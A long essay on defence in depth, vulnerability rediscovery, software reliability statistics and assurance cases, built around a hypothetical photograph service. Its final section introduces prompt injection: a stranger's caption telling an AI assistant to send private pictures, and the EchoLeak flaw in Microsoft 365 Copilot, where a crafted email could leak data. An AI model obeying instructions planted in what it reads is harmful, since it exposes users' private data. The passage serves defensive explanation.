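The monitor is the better second layer, even though it is worse by itself, and it is much less vulnerable to attackers who change their methods. Littlewood and Strigini therefore want evaluators to report how well products detect each type of attack, since attackers control the mix of attacks and can make an average detection rate misleading.

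In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) checked 18 years of records in the US National Vulnerability Database for vulnerabilities that affected more than one of 11 operating systems. They found few shared vulnerabilities for several combinations of systems. A service that keeps copies of its data on such a combination could make it harder for one exploit to reach every copy.

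But the database includes only vulnerabilities that somebody found and reported, and its records may not list every system that a flaw affects. Even if systems share few vulnerabilities, attackers need just one shared vulnerability, or a separate exploit for each system, to compromise them all. Different operating systems also don't help if they all run the same vulnerable software, such as Log4j, which ran on any system that supported Java.

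### How redundancy can reduce safety

Even a layer that works well by itself can make the whole system less safe. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, many people called for more guards at US nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might make them less secure.

Adding guards can make a site less secure, partly because any guard might secretly be working for the thieves. If the probability is one in 1,000 for each guard, and one insider is enough to let thieves in, increasing the number of guards from 5 to 20 raises the risk from this source from about 0.5 to 2 per cent. Guards may also pay less attention because they expect someone else to notice an intruder, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested Sagan's argument, which proposed these three mechanisms, in a computer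 simulation and found support for two of them. A simulation can show that a mechanism is plausible, but not how often it occurs at real sites.

Equipment can have similar effects. In 1966, a piece of metal that the designers of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

A second guard may be well worth having even if a twentieth is not, so Sagan's argument doesn't mean that fewer guards are always better. The same is true of code reviewers at the photograph service. Three reviewers who each assume that the other two have read a change carefully may find fewer mistakes than one who knows that nobody else will look.

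### What makes layers different

Layers are more likely to fail separately if they work by different mechanisms. For example, fooling a scanner doesn't help an attacker escape from a sandbox. But if a sandbox and an alarm rely on the same kernel, an attacker who takes over the kernel can disable both.

Using different suppliers can also help, as long as their products are really different. Two image programs from competing companies may include the same free decoding library, so the team has to check what each product contains as well as who sells it.

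Layers can also fail together because they rely on the same data. Two scanners that get their lists of malicious files from the same source will both miss a new file that the source hasn't listed. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and code, which may be one reason they make the same mistakes.

Shared assumptions are the hardest to notice. CrowdStrike's validator and tests were separate checks, but neither caught that the sensor supplied one value too few. If the specification for the photograph service doesn't mention location data, five separately written resizers may all reveal where users live, in which case a vote among them won't catch the error.

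A team can partly measure how often layers miss the same attacks by testing each layer alone against the same set of attacks. The result covers only the attacks tried. Without such evidence, the team can assume only that two layers together stop at least as many attacks as the better one alone, provided neither interferes with the other. If each layer misses one attack in 100, the two together miss at most one in 100.

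Littlewood and Strigini show that the team can sometimes make a stronger claim by applying this rule to each type of attack separately. In the example above, the scanner and the monitor together miss at most 1 per cent of known attacks and 20 per cent of new ones. With the present mix of 90 per cent known attacks and 10 per cent new ones, they miss at most 2.9 per cent of all attacks (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20), even if their misses overlap as much as possible. For two scanners the limit is 9.9 per cent, the same as for one.

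## Does fixing the flaws that are found leave fewer for attackers?

A team that searches its own software for flaws hopes to find the same ones that attackers would find. This differs from adding a second layer of defence, where the team hopes the two layers will miss different attacks.

Suppose the photograph service's engineers find and fix 100 flaws in the software they run, and an attacker searching separately has found 80. If the software began with 200 flaws, all equally easy to find, the two lists would share about 100 × 80 ÷ 200 = 40, so the fixes would remove half of the flaws the attacker had found. If it began with 20,000, the lists would most likely share none, and the attacker would still have all 80.

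Security researchers have argued since the early 2000s about which case is closer to real software.

### Rescorla's argument against looking

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security engineer Eric Rescorla argued that routine flaw-hunting might do more harm than good. People who find a flaw usually report it, and the supplier publishes a fix. The fix reveals the flaw to attackers who might never have found it, and they can exploit it against the many users who are slow to install the fix.

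Let C_pub be the damage attackers do once a flaw is public, and C_priv the extra damage they do if they find it first and use it secretly. Publishing a flaw costs C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw too, with probability p, and then it costs both amounts. Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If software has a huge number of flaws and people find them in random order, p is close to zero and publishing is a mistake. Rescorla reasoned that if searchers were using up a program's flaws, they should find fewer as it aged. He found no statistically significant decline in the rate of discovery for any of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0. He then grouped 1,391 flaws by the year they entered the software, and the rate clearly declined only for the 1999 group. Pooling all the data exaggerates any decline,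 because new programs can't yet have old flaws, but even then the fitted curve implied that half the flaws would still be there after nearly three years.

Rescorla thought even this slow decline would not justify publishing, because people generally prefer damage later to damage now. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, publishing would be worthwhile only if a flaw did at least 12 per cent more damage when attackers found it first. He doubted that the difference was that large, partly because of a claim that secret flaws become public after about a month.

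He admitted that his data were poor. He could not detect a benefit from looking for flaws, but he did not show that there is none. He also made an exception for research into new classes of flaw.

Some readers disagreed with Rescorla about p. Thor Lancelot Simon wrote on a mailing list that, in his long experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Another correspondent in the discussion thought Rescorla had underestimated C_priv, because a self-spreading program could use a secret flaw against the whole internet before anyone had a defence.

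In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment looked for repeat discoveries in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Microsoft credited outsiders with finding 182 flaws, of which 14, or 7.7 per cent, had been found independently by at least two people. The true share is probably higher, because Ozment could count only repeat discoveries made while Microsoft was preparing a fix, which usually took months.

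Ozment also explained why different searchers find the same flaws. They use similar tools, and when someone describes a new kind of flaw or a new target, many people go looking at once. For example, between August and October 2004, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries, the same kind of software as the photograph service's decoder.

This shows that p isn't zero. But if p is 7.7 per cent, publishing is still better under Rescorla's formula only if secret use does more than 12 times as much damage as public use. The argument therefore depends on how much p grows over a flaw's life, and on how much damage secret and public use each do.

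### Estimating the number of flaws from two searches

The overlap between two searches can also be used to estimate how many flaws there are. Ecologists use the same method, called *capture–recapture*, to count fish. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws, a second finds 80, and four are on both lists. The second search found 4 per cent of the flaws on the first list. If it also found 4 per cent of all the flaws, the total is 80 ÷ 0.04 = 2,000. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap.

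Because the overlap is so small, chance affects the estimate a lot. Two similar searches could easily have shared one flaw or ten, so the usual 95 per cent range for the total number of flaws runs from about 800 to 7,300.

A more serious problem is that some flaws are easier for everyone to find. Software might have 100 easy flaws, each with a one in five chance of turning up in a search, and 8,000 hard ones, each with a one in 100 chance. A search would find about 20 easy flaws and 80 hard ones. Two such searches would both find about four easy flaws (100 × 0.2²) and 0.8 hard ones (8,000 × 0.01²), or 4.8 in all. The estimate would be 100 × 100 ÷ 4.8, or about 2,100, but the software has 8,100.

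The cause is shared difficulty, as with Eckhardt and Lee's programs that fail together. Flaws that are easy for one searcher to find tend to be easy for others. The method can also err in the opposite direction. If one team studies only the decoder and the other only the login page, they will find no flaws in common, and the method's estimate of the total will be infinite.

In the same example, fixing everything the first search found removes 20 per cent of the easy flaws on an attacker's list but only 1 per cent of the hard ones. So the fixes could noticeably hinder an attacker who can find only easy flaws but barely affect a skilled one.

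### How long flaws last

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter repeated Rescorla's test in 2006 with better data. They chose OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority, and traced each flaw through the project's records to the version that introduced it. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. A model fitted to the reports suggested that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws.

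This is fairly good evidence that a determined project can deplete its supply of old flaws, but the process was slow. Half of the old flaws that were found had gone undiscovered for at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter also could not measure how hard people were looking, so reports may have fallen because flaw-hunters lost interest in OpenBSD. Rescorla's data have the same weakness, because a steady rate of discovery could hide a shrinking supply if more people were searching each year.

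In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. The number of remaining known flaws per line of code generally fell in both. They warn that the most recent versions may look better than they are because people haven't yet found their flaws. They also found no sign that programmers were writing safer new code, so new flaws kept replacing some of the old ones. Android's memory-safety flaws fell partly because Google prevented new ones by writing new code in Rust.

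Half of the OpenBSD flaws lasted more than 477 days and half of the Firefox flaws more than 308. These figures may be too low, because Shi and colleagues dated each flaw from the newest line of code that its fix changed. Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022) that flaws in large open-source projects last about four years on average, ranging from about two years in Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

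### How often someone else finds the same flaw

These studies count reported flaws, but attackers keep theirs secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 report by Ablon and Bogart for the research institute RAND, addressed the question more directly by studying a private collection of zero-days. According to Threatpost, the collection contained 200 flaws, 40 per cent of which were still not public.

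Other people found and published only about 5.7 per cent of such a stock in a year. An attacker with 80 flaws would lose four or five, and could probably replace them. Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, slides from a talk on the research, reports an average of 6.9 years between private discovery and publication. The Intercept (2017) reports that a quarter of the flaws became public within 18 months, that another quarter stayed private for about a decade or more, and that severe flaws did not become public sooner than minor ones.

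The low rate of rediscovery supports Rescorla's view that p is small. But the long lives undermine his belief that secret flaws soon become known, so C_priv may be much larger than he assumed. The collection may also be unusual. Brown, who sells exploits, told Motherboard that in his experience the average life was closer to one year, and that patching, disclosures and zero-days had all become much more common over the previous five years or so.

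*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) studied more than 2,600 reported flaws in products such as the Chrome browser and Android, and found that 12.7 per cent had been found independently more than once. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. The paper's first version had estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws were rediscovered within a year, but *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) announced that this version contained two mistakes.

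Their rate is probably higher than RAND's because the two studies looked at different flaws. Flaws reported to suppliers include many that are easy to find, while a private collector has reason to keep those that others are unlikely to notice. RAND's figure is more relevant for judging whether fixes take flaws away from skilled attackers, although it comes from a single collection.

Rediscoveries also tend to come soon after the original disclosure. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of those in Chrome and Android came within a month. The best-known case is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message, state its length and ask for it back. It did not check the length, so an attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords.

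Heartbleed was in released versions of OpenSSL from March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google found it in March 2014, and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish company, found it separately within about two weeks. If each discovery had been equally likely on any day in those two years, the chance of two coming so close together would have been only about 4 per cent. People remember Heartbleed partly because of this coincidence, so it is weak evidence of how often separate teams find the same flaw at about the same time. The timing may also not have been pure chance. In February 2014 Apple had fixed an embarrassing flaw in its own software for the same encryption protocol, which may have led people to examine other software for that protocol.

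Once someone finds a flaw that has survived for years, others may therefore be much more likely than before to find it too. That is a reason to fix it quickly, even if few flaws are found twice.

### What AI search has changed

Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers compared how many flaws were disclosed from January 2025 to August 2026 with how many attackers used. Monthly disclosures more than doubled in 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The researchers saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year.

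The other 430 fixes may still have prevented attacks, because nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used. Some attacks also go unnoticed, and attackers may still use flaws from recent months. The doubling suggests that searchers are not running out of flaws. But it doesn't show whether each flaw is becoming more difficult to find, because they have also been searching much harder, with AI.

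Attackers' use of zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, although it should eventually fall if fixing flaws leaves fewer for attackers. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's earlier annual counts as 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so 11 a month would set a record. Much of the rise may come from August, when the count was 22 according to the newsletter AI Central (2026). If so, the other seven months averaged about nine, and chance could explain the difference from 2025. The counts also rise when defenders get better at noticing attacks.

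Some evidence suggests that AI finds the flaws attackers want. Half of the flaws that Google's researchers attributed to AI let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine, compared with 26 per cent of the rest. The researchers think this is mainly because companies point AI at their most sensitive software. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker the company had caught with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. Google found the exploit before the attacker could use it widely, and thinks this may have prevented a large attack.

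AI may also make it more common for separate searchers to find the same flaws. In August 2026, according to AI Central, the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two serious flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites. Researchers at another company, Wiz, found the same flaws days later with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The faulty code was more than ten years old. If this account is right, the case resembles Heartbleed, and new tools led both companies to the flaws. OpenAI also says one of its tools independently found the faulty code behind four of six flaws later fixed in dnsmasq, a program common in home routers.

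People notice and report coincidences, so these cases can't show how common they are. AI Central also reports that in June an AI agent from the company depthfirst found 21 previously unknown flaws in FFmpeg, a well-studied video library in which Anthropic's Mythos model had separately found one.

If attackers and defenders use similar models, though, the case for searching is stronger. Defenders can run a model on their own code before attackers do, and the fixes will remove many of the flaws that attackers would have found. In Rescorla's formula, if p rises to a half, publishing a flaw is worthwhile as long as secret use does more damage than public use.

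The benefit may not last long, because a newer model can find many flaws that an older one missed, as happened in OpenAI's searches of Linux. Defenders who have found every flaw one model can find will have to search again when attackers get the next model.

### The days after a patch

A fix shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new versions of a program, see which check the developers added, and work out what input it blocks. Developers of open-source software sometimes put a fix in their public code weeks or months before they tell users to install it, so attackers may not have to wait for an announcement.

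AI may be helping attackers exploit disclosed flaws faster. Google's researchers suggest that most of the growth in exploitation comes from flaws that were already public, and that attackers may be using language models to turn patches and announcements into exploits. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven days.

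An invented example shows how much the speed of installation matters. Suppose 1,000 companies use the photograph service's decoder, and an attacker has a one in ten chance of finding a certain flaw if nobody publishes it. An attacker who found it could use it secretly for a year. Measured in days of exposure, the damage from that secret use, C_priv, is 365,000 company-days.

| Average time to install the fix | Exposure if the flaw is published | Expected exposure if nobody publishes it |
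|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3,000 | 36,800 |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 39,500 |
| 90 days | 90,000 | 45,500 |

Publishing a flaw is better only if companies take less than about 41 days on average to fix it. The real limit is probably shorter, because a published flaw is available to every attacker rather than just one.

Rescorla himself recommended automatic updates for this reason. A company that runs its own service can do even better, because it can repair its servers without telling anyone. Help Net Security notes that cloud companies often fix AI-discovered flaws this way, so public counts leave them out. The photograph service's team can install a new decoder the day it comes out, but a hospital that has to test every update first may be worse off because of the same discovery, at least for a few weeks.

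### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Counts of reported flaws can't show whether fewer remain, because the effort spent looking for them keeps changing. That effort is much easier to measure when AI does the searching. A company could have a model search an old version of a program, fix the flaws it finds, and repeat the search with the same model and budget. If the flaws are running out, each search should find fewer. Repeating the test with a newer model would show how many of the original flaws the first model couldn't find.

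A more useful measure is the overlap between the flaws defenders find and the flaws attackers use. Whenever someone catches a new zero-day in an attack, the supplier could check whether the flaw was already in its queue of unfixed reports, or whether a standard AI search of the affected version would have found it. If most attacks used such flaws, faster searching and fixing would stop many of them. If hardly any did, attackers would be using flaws that defenders don't find, and containment would be the better investment.

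Suppliers would also need to publish how quickly customers install each fix and how many attacks happen before they do. The hardest thing to measure is how long attackers take to replace a flaw that has been fixed. Exploit prices give a rough indication, since they should rise as usable flaws become scarcer, but they also rise when demand grows.

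## Can a rare catastrophe be ruled out before deployment?

A team that can't tell how many flaws remain in its software may still be able to put an upper bound on how often those flaws cause harm. For example, before the photograph service opens, its team might want to know that strangers will almost never see private pictures. The obvious way to find out is to try the service many times and count the failures.

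### What a run of successful tests shows

Suppose each upload has the same unknown probability p of causing a failure, independently of the others. The probability that n uploads all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team can work out how large p would have to be for such a run to happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If p were above 3/n, the team would have seen a failure more than 95 per cent of the time. It can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below this limit. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded from 2.996. For 99 per cent confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

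After a million successful test uploads, the team can claim that p, the probability that an upload fails, is below three in a million. At a million uploads a day, that still allows up to three failures a day on average.

Even this claim holds only under strict conditions, which Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) set out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. The test inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the inputs in use, not just a similar one. The result of one run must not depend on earlier runs, the probability of failure must stay constant, and someone must notice every failure. Nothing in the surroundings may affect the software without the testers knowing. In one case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

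Companies sometimes want to use old logs instead of new tests. Ladkin and Littlewood consider a client whose operating system has run for about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. They don't see how the client could show that future inputs will match past ones, because the exact sequence of inputs a computer receives between being switched on and off hardly ever recurs.

### Ten billion hours of testing

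Aircraft designers need failure rates far lower than three in a million. A common requirement is no more than one catastrophic failure of a given kind in a billion hours of flight. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows why this figure is reasonable. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about 10 million hours. If 100 different conditions could each cause a catastrophe, each must occur no more than about once in a billion hours to keep the expected number of catastrophes over the fleet's lifetime to one.

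*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. If engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. To be 95 per cent confident that the system met the target, they would have to run the copies for about three times as long without a failure, and start again whenever they changed the software.

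Adding separately written versions of the program doesn't solve the problem, because engineers can't assume that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure, so engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

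### Extrapolating from bugs already fixed

Engineers usually find and fix many bugs during testing, and the software fails less often as they do. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to this improvement and extends it into the future. If the curve were accurate, engineers might not have to wait for the rarest failures to occur.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which researchers removed bugs from a program and measured how often it failed. It failed on 98 per cent of inputs at the first measurement and on 0.08 per cent at the sixth. On the curve fitted to these data, each fix divides the failure rate by about four. A flight system that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours. To keep its chance of failure over that time to one in a billion, it can fail on only about one input in 360 trillion. According to the curve, engineers would reach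 that target after removing 23 bugs.

Engineers can't remove a bug until they have found it. According to the curve, the 23rd bug causes a failure about once in 107 trillion inputs, or once in 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even if the curve stayed accurate for the rarest bugs.

In testing, as in fuzzing, each new bug tends to take longer to find than the last, and fixing it improves reliability less. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives figures for a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose only from about five minutes to 18. In a large study of IBM software, about a third of the faults would each appear only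 once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

A fix can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one. For critical software, Littlewood therefore recommends treating the program after its last fix as a new program and counting only the tests since then as evidence of its reliability.

### How little a clean record promises

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free record tells us about the future. They assumed that failures happen at a constant but unknown average rate λ, and that the observer starts with no idea what λ is. After t₀ hours without a failure, high values of λ look unlikely, and the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt) for each value of λ, and averaging over all of them gives

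∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. The chance of another 10,000 is only 9 per cent, and the chance of another million is 0.1 per cent.

Observers who start with more knowledge can be more optimistic, but mostly because of what they already believed. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000 hours. That person essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

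A company might justify its belief that a new product will succeed by pointing to its good engineering methods. If the same methods have produced n successful products out of n, and we knew nothing about the methods beforehand, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is like the old ones and that the old ones are known to have succeeded.

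Some systems are extraordinarily reliable. Bell's telephone switches in the US reportedly met their requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even when engineers build such a system, nobody can know it is this reliable until it has been in use for a very long time.

### When an attacker picks the test

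The limit on p covers only the inputs that ordinary users send, and an attacker can choose others. Ladkin and Littlewood note that some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. Records of ordinary use usually don't include that combination, so they look perfect, but an insider who knows it could keep the software out of action almost continuously.

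Testing every possible input would remove the attacker's advantage, provided the testers can recognise every failure. This is sometimes practical. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests of a control program at 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that rate, a team with 32 cores could test every combination of three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings, about 134 million cases, within a day. Testing every combination of a picture's width and height, at 32 bits each, would take the same equipment about 57 million years.

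### A tested channel and a simple one

For larger programs, only proof can cover every input. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they didn't think any such cases existed yet. The seL4 proof has since covered a whole kernel, although it depends on assumptions about the hardware. Proof works best on simple designs, which often can't do everything users need.

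Littlewood and Rushby found a way to combine a complicated system with a simple one. They modeled it on the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor by itself. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to credibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system does much less and doesn't rely on software.

Call the complicated system A and the simple one B. A *demand* is an occasion on which the reactor needs to shut down. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a demand, which engineers can estimate by testing. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The reactor fails to shut down only if both systems fail. An imperfect B would probably still work on most demands, but Littlewood and Rushby cautiously suppose that it fails whenever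 A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs to find the chance that both fail together, because both tend to fail on the same hard inputs. But whether a program contains a flaw doesn't change from one input to the next, so a hard input makes one program more likely to fail without making the other any more likely to contain a flaw.

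The two systems may still share a mistake, for example if the engineers misunderstood when the reactor needs to shut down. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability C that something defeats both. They suggest C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², which gives

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B ≈ 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Showing this directly with 99 per cent confidence would take about 230,000 demands without a failure, compared with only 4,600 to show that A fails no more than once in 1,000 demands.

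p_B is the least well-supported number, because engineers, as Littlewood and Rushby admit, have no experience of estimating the probability that a program is imperfect. To support a figure of one in 100 by the earlier rule, they would need about 300 similar programs, all known to be perfect. They might also be wrong about both p_A and p_B. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) deals with this doubt, and Littlewood and Rushby sum up its approach as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If engineers are 95 per cent sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent sure that p_B is too, they can be at least 85 per cent sure that the product is below 10⁻⁸. That leaves up to a 15 per cent chance that the true figure is higher, perhaps much higher.

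C also limits what better engineering can achieve. If p_A and p_B both fell to 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay at about 10⁻⁵. A fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows why engineers hesitate to choose a smaller C. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks, and the aircraft used whichever one appeared healthier. The chosen computer had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device detected that some tanks were nearly empty, but its warning could reach the crew only if both computers had failed. Two engines stopped although other tanks held plenty of fuel, and the crew landed at Amsterdam. The designers had made both the choice of computer and the separate warning depend on the same mistaken idea of a healthy computer.

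The photograph service's team could use this design to protect private pictures. The main program would apply all the sharing rules, and a very small second program would check whether the viewer is on the owner's list. Either could refuse a request. An attacker would look for requests that the main program wrongly allows, so p_A would no longer lower the limit, which would rise to about p_B, or one in 100. This is far worse than 2 × 10⁻⁵, but it holds for any requests the attacker chooses, because a perfect second program does not fail on any request.

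### Whether to give figures at all

Butler and Finelli thought their result left engineers in "a terrible bind". Engineers could accept a reliability requirement modest enough to test, or keep a stricter one and give up on measuring whether the software met it. Aviation chose the second. The committee that wrote DO-178B, the 1992 guidelines for aircraft software, decided that no available method gave trustworthy failure probabilities, and set out good development practices instead. This avoids false precision and encourages engineers to look for faults they can repair rather than argue about a probability nobody can check.

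Littlewood objects that the aircraft's safety analysis still depends on the software being extremely reliable, and that nobody has shown that good practice is enough to make it so. He thinks engineers should make modest numerical claims about the software's reliability and design the rest of the system so that this level is enough. At Sizewell B, the primary system was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. The experts decided the evidence supported only one in 1,000. The plant's owners then re-examined the safety of the whole plant and found that this was sufficient.

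Ashmore gives another reason to estimate the figure, even roughly. A team that uses an unrealistic value may spend its money on the wrong part. Suppose a mechanical part fails with probability 10⁻² and a program backs it up, while a separate component, whose failure would be just as serious, fails with probability 10⁻⁵. If engineers enter an absurdly low value for the program, such as 10⁻³¹, as they sometimes do for software, the separate component looks like the main danger. But if the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the program and the mechanical part fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, which is ten times the risk from the separate component.

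The case for giving a rough estimate of risk is much stronger for accidental failures than for attacks by a clever adversary. For accidents, an estimate within a factor of ten is often good enough for choosing what to improve, and declining to give a number doesn't make the risk any smaller.

### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Engineers call it a *safety case* when the claim is about safety. It can combine test results, proofs and expert judgement, even though these can't be measured on the same scale. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) recommends that developers produce direct evidence about the particular system instead of relying on how well a prescribed practice usually works.

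The photograph service's team might write this one:

- **Claim:** an attacker who takes over the decoder can't see other users' pictures.
- **Argument:** the decoder could get pictures only from its own memory, from files or over the network. It handles one picture and then shuts down, and the sandbox blocks files and the network.
- **Evidence:** the sandbox settings, and the results of tests in which a hostile program tried to get out.

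Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute recommend looking for reasons the claim could fail, which they call *defeaters*, and distinguish three kinds. One kind contradicts the claim, such as a real leak of a picture through the decoder. Another casts doubt on the evidence, perhaps because the tests used stricter settings than the live service. The third breaks the reasoning, as Spectre would if the argument had not considered that way of getting data. The team answers each defeater with more evidence, changes the design, or records it as a remaining doubt.

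### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that fuel had probably escaped and touched a pipe carrying very hot air. Engineers had created the danger in stages. They installed the pipe in about 1969, extended the hot-air system a decade later and then added equipment for refuelling in flight.

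BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared most of the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave called it the best opportunity to catch the design flaws before the accident. It failed because most of the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was "safe anyway" and treated the case as paperwork to document this. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, but the work still passed as complete.

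Thirty years of flying without such a fire was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if nothing about the aircraft had changed, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give only an even chance of another 30 years without one. In fact, the aircraft and its use had changed several times.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would concentrate on what could go wrong. Leveson has similarly argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look mainly for evidence that it is. Searching for defeaters, or reasons the safety argument might be wrong, is a sensible remedy, but there is little experimental evidence of how well it works, and the Nimrod team's list of hazards did not prevent the crash. A company could improve its chances by paying a separate group to find defeaters and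 letting that group delay the launch.

### Allowing for causes nobody has listed

None of these methods escapes the need to assume something about causes of failure that nobody has thought of.

| Evidence | What engineers who rely on it assume about unlisted causes |
|---|---|
| A run of successful tests | They are no more common in use than in the tests |
| A trend in bugs already fixed | They become rarer along the same curve, and fixes don't add worse ones |
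| A proof | They can't act through anything the specification or the hardware model leaves out |
| A tested channel and a simple one | The chance that one of them defeats both channels is no more than C |
| An assurance case | People who looked for objections would have found the important ones |

British regulators allow for unforeseen causes of failure through *claim limits*. Assessors commonly refuse to accept a probability of failure below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any one system, however good the evidence looks. Nobody can test whether this allowance is big enough, but it stops engineers from claiming a risk of one in a billion. It also forces them to add a separate protection or reduce the possible loss when one in 100,000 is still too high. For example, if the photograph service's team can't accept that chance of leaking the whole archive, it could encrypt old pictures with keys that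 only their owners hold, so that breaking into the archive would not be enough to reveal them.

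## Which methods work for AI models that read untrusted input

Engineers can't specify a program that reads and answers ordinary language nearly as exactly as the photograph service's decoder, whose job is to turn a file into a grid of pixels. Suppose the service adds a language model assistant that can search a user's private pictures, read other people's captions and comments, and send messages. A user can then ask it to find the best holiday pictures and send them to a friend.

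A stranger can now write a caption telling the assistant to send them private pictures, and the assistant might do it. In a *prompt injection* like this, someone places text in material that an AI model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a real flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. A specially written email could have exposed sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

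### How a language model differs from a decoder

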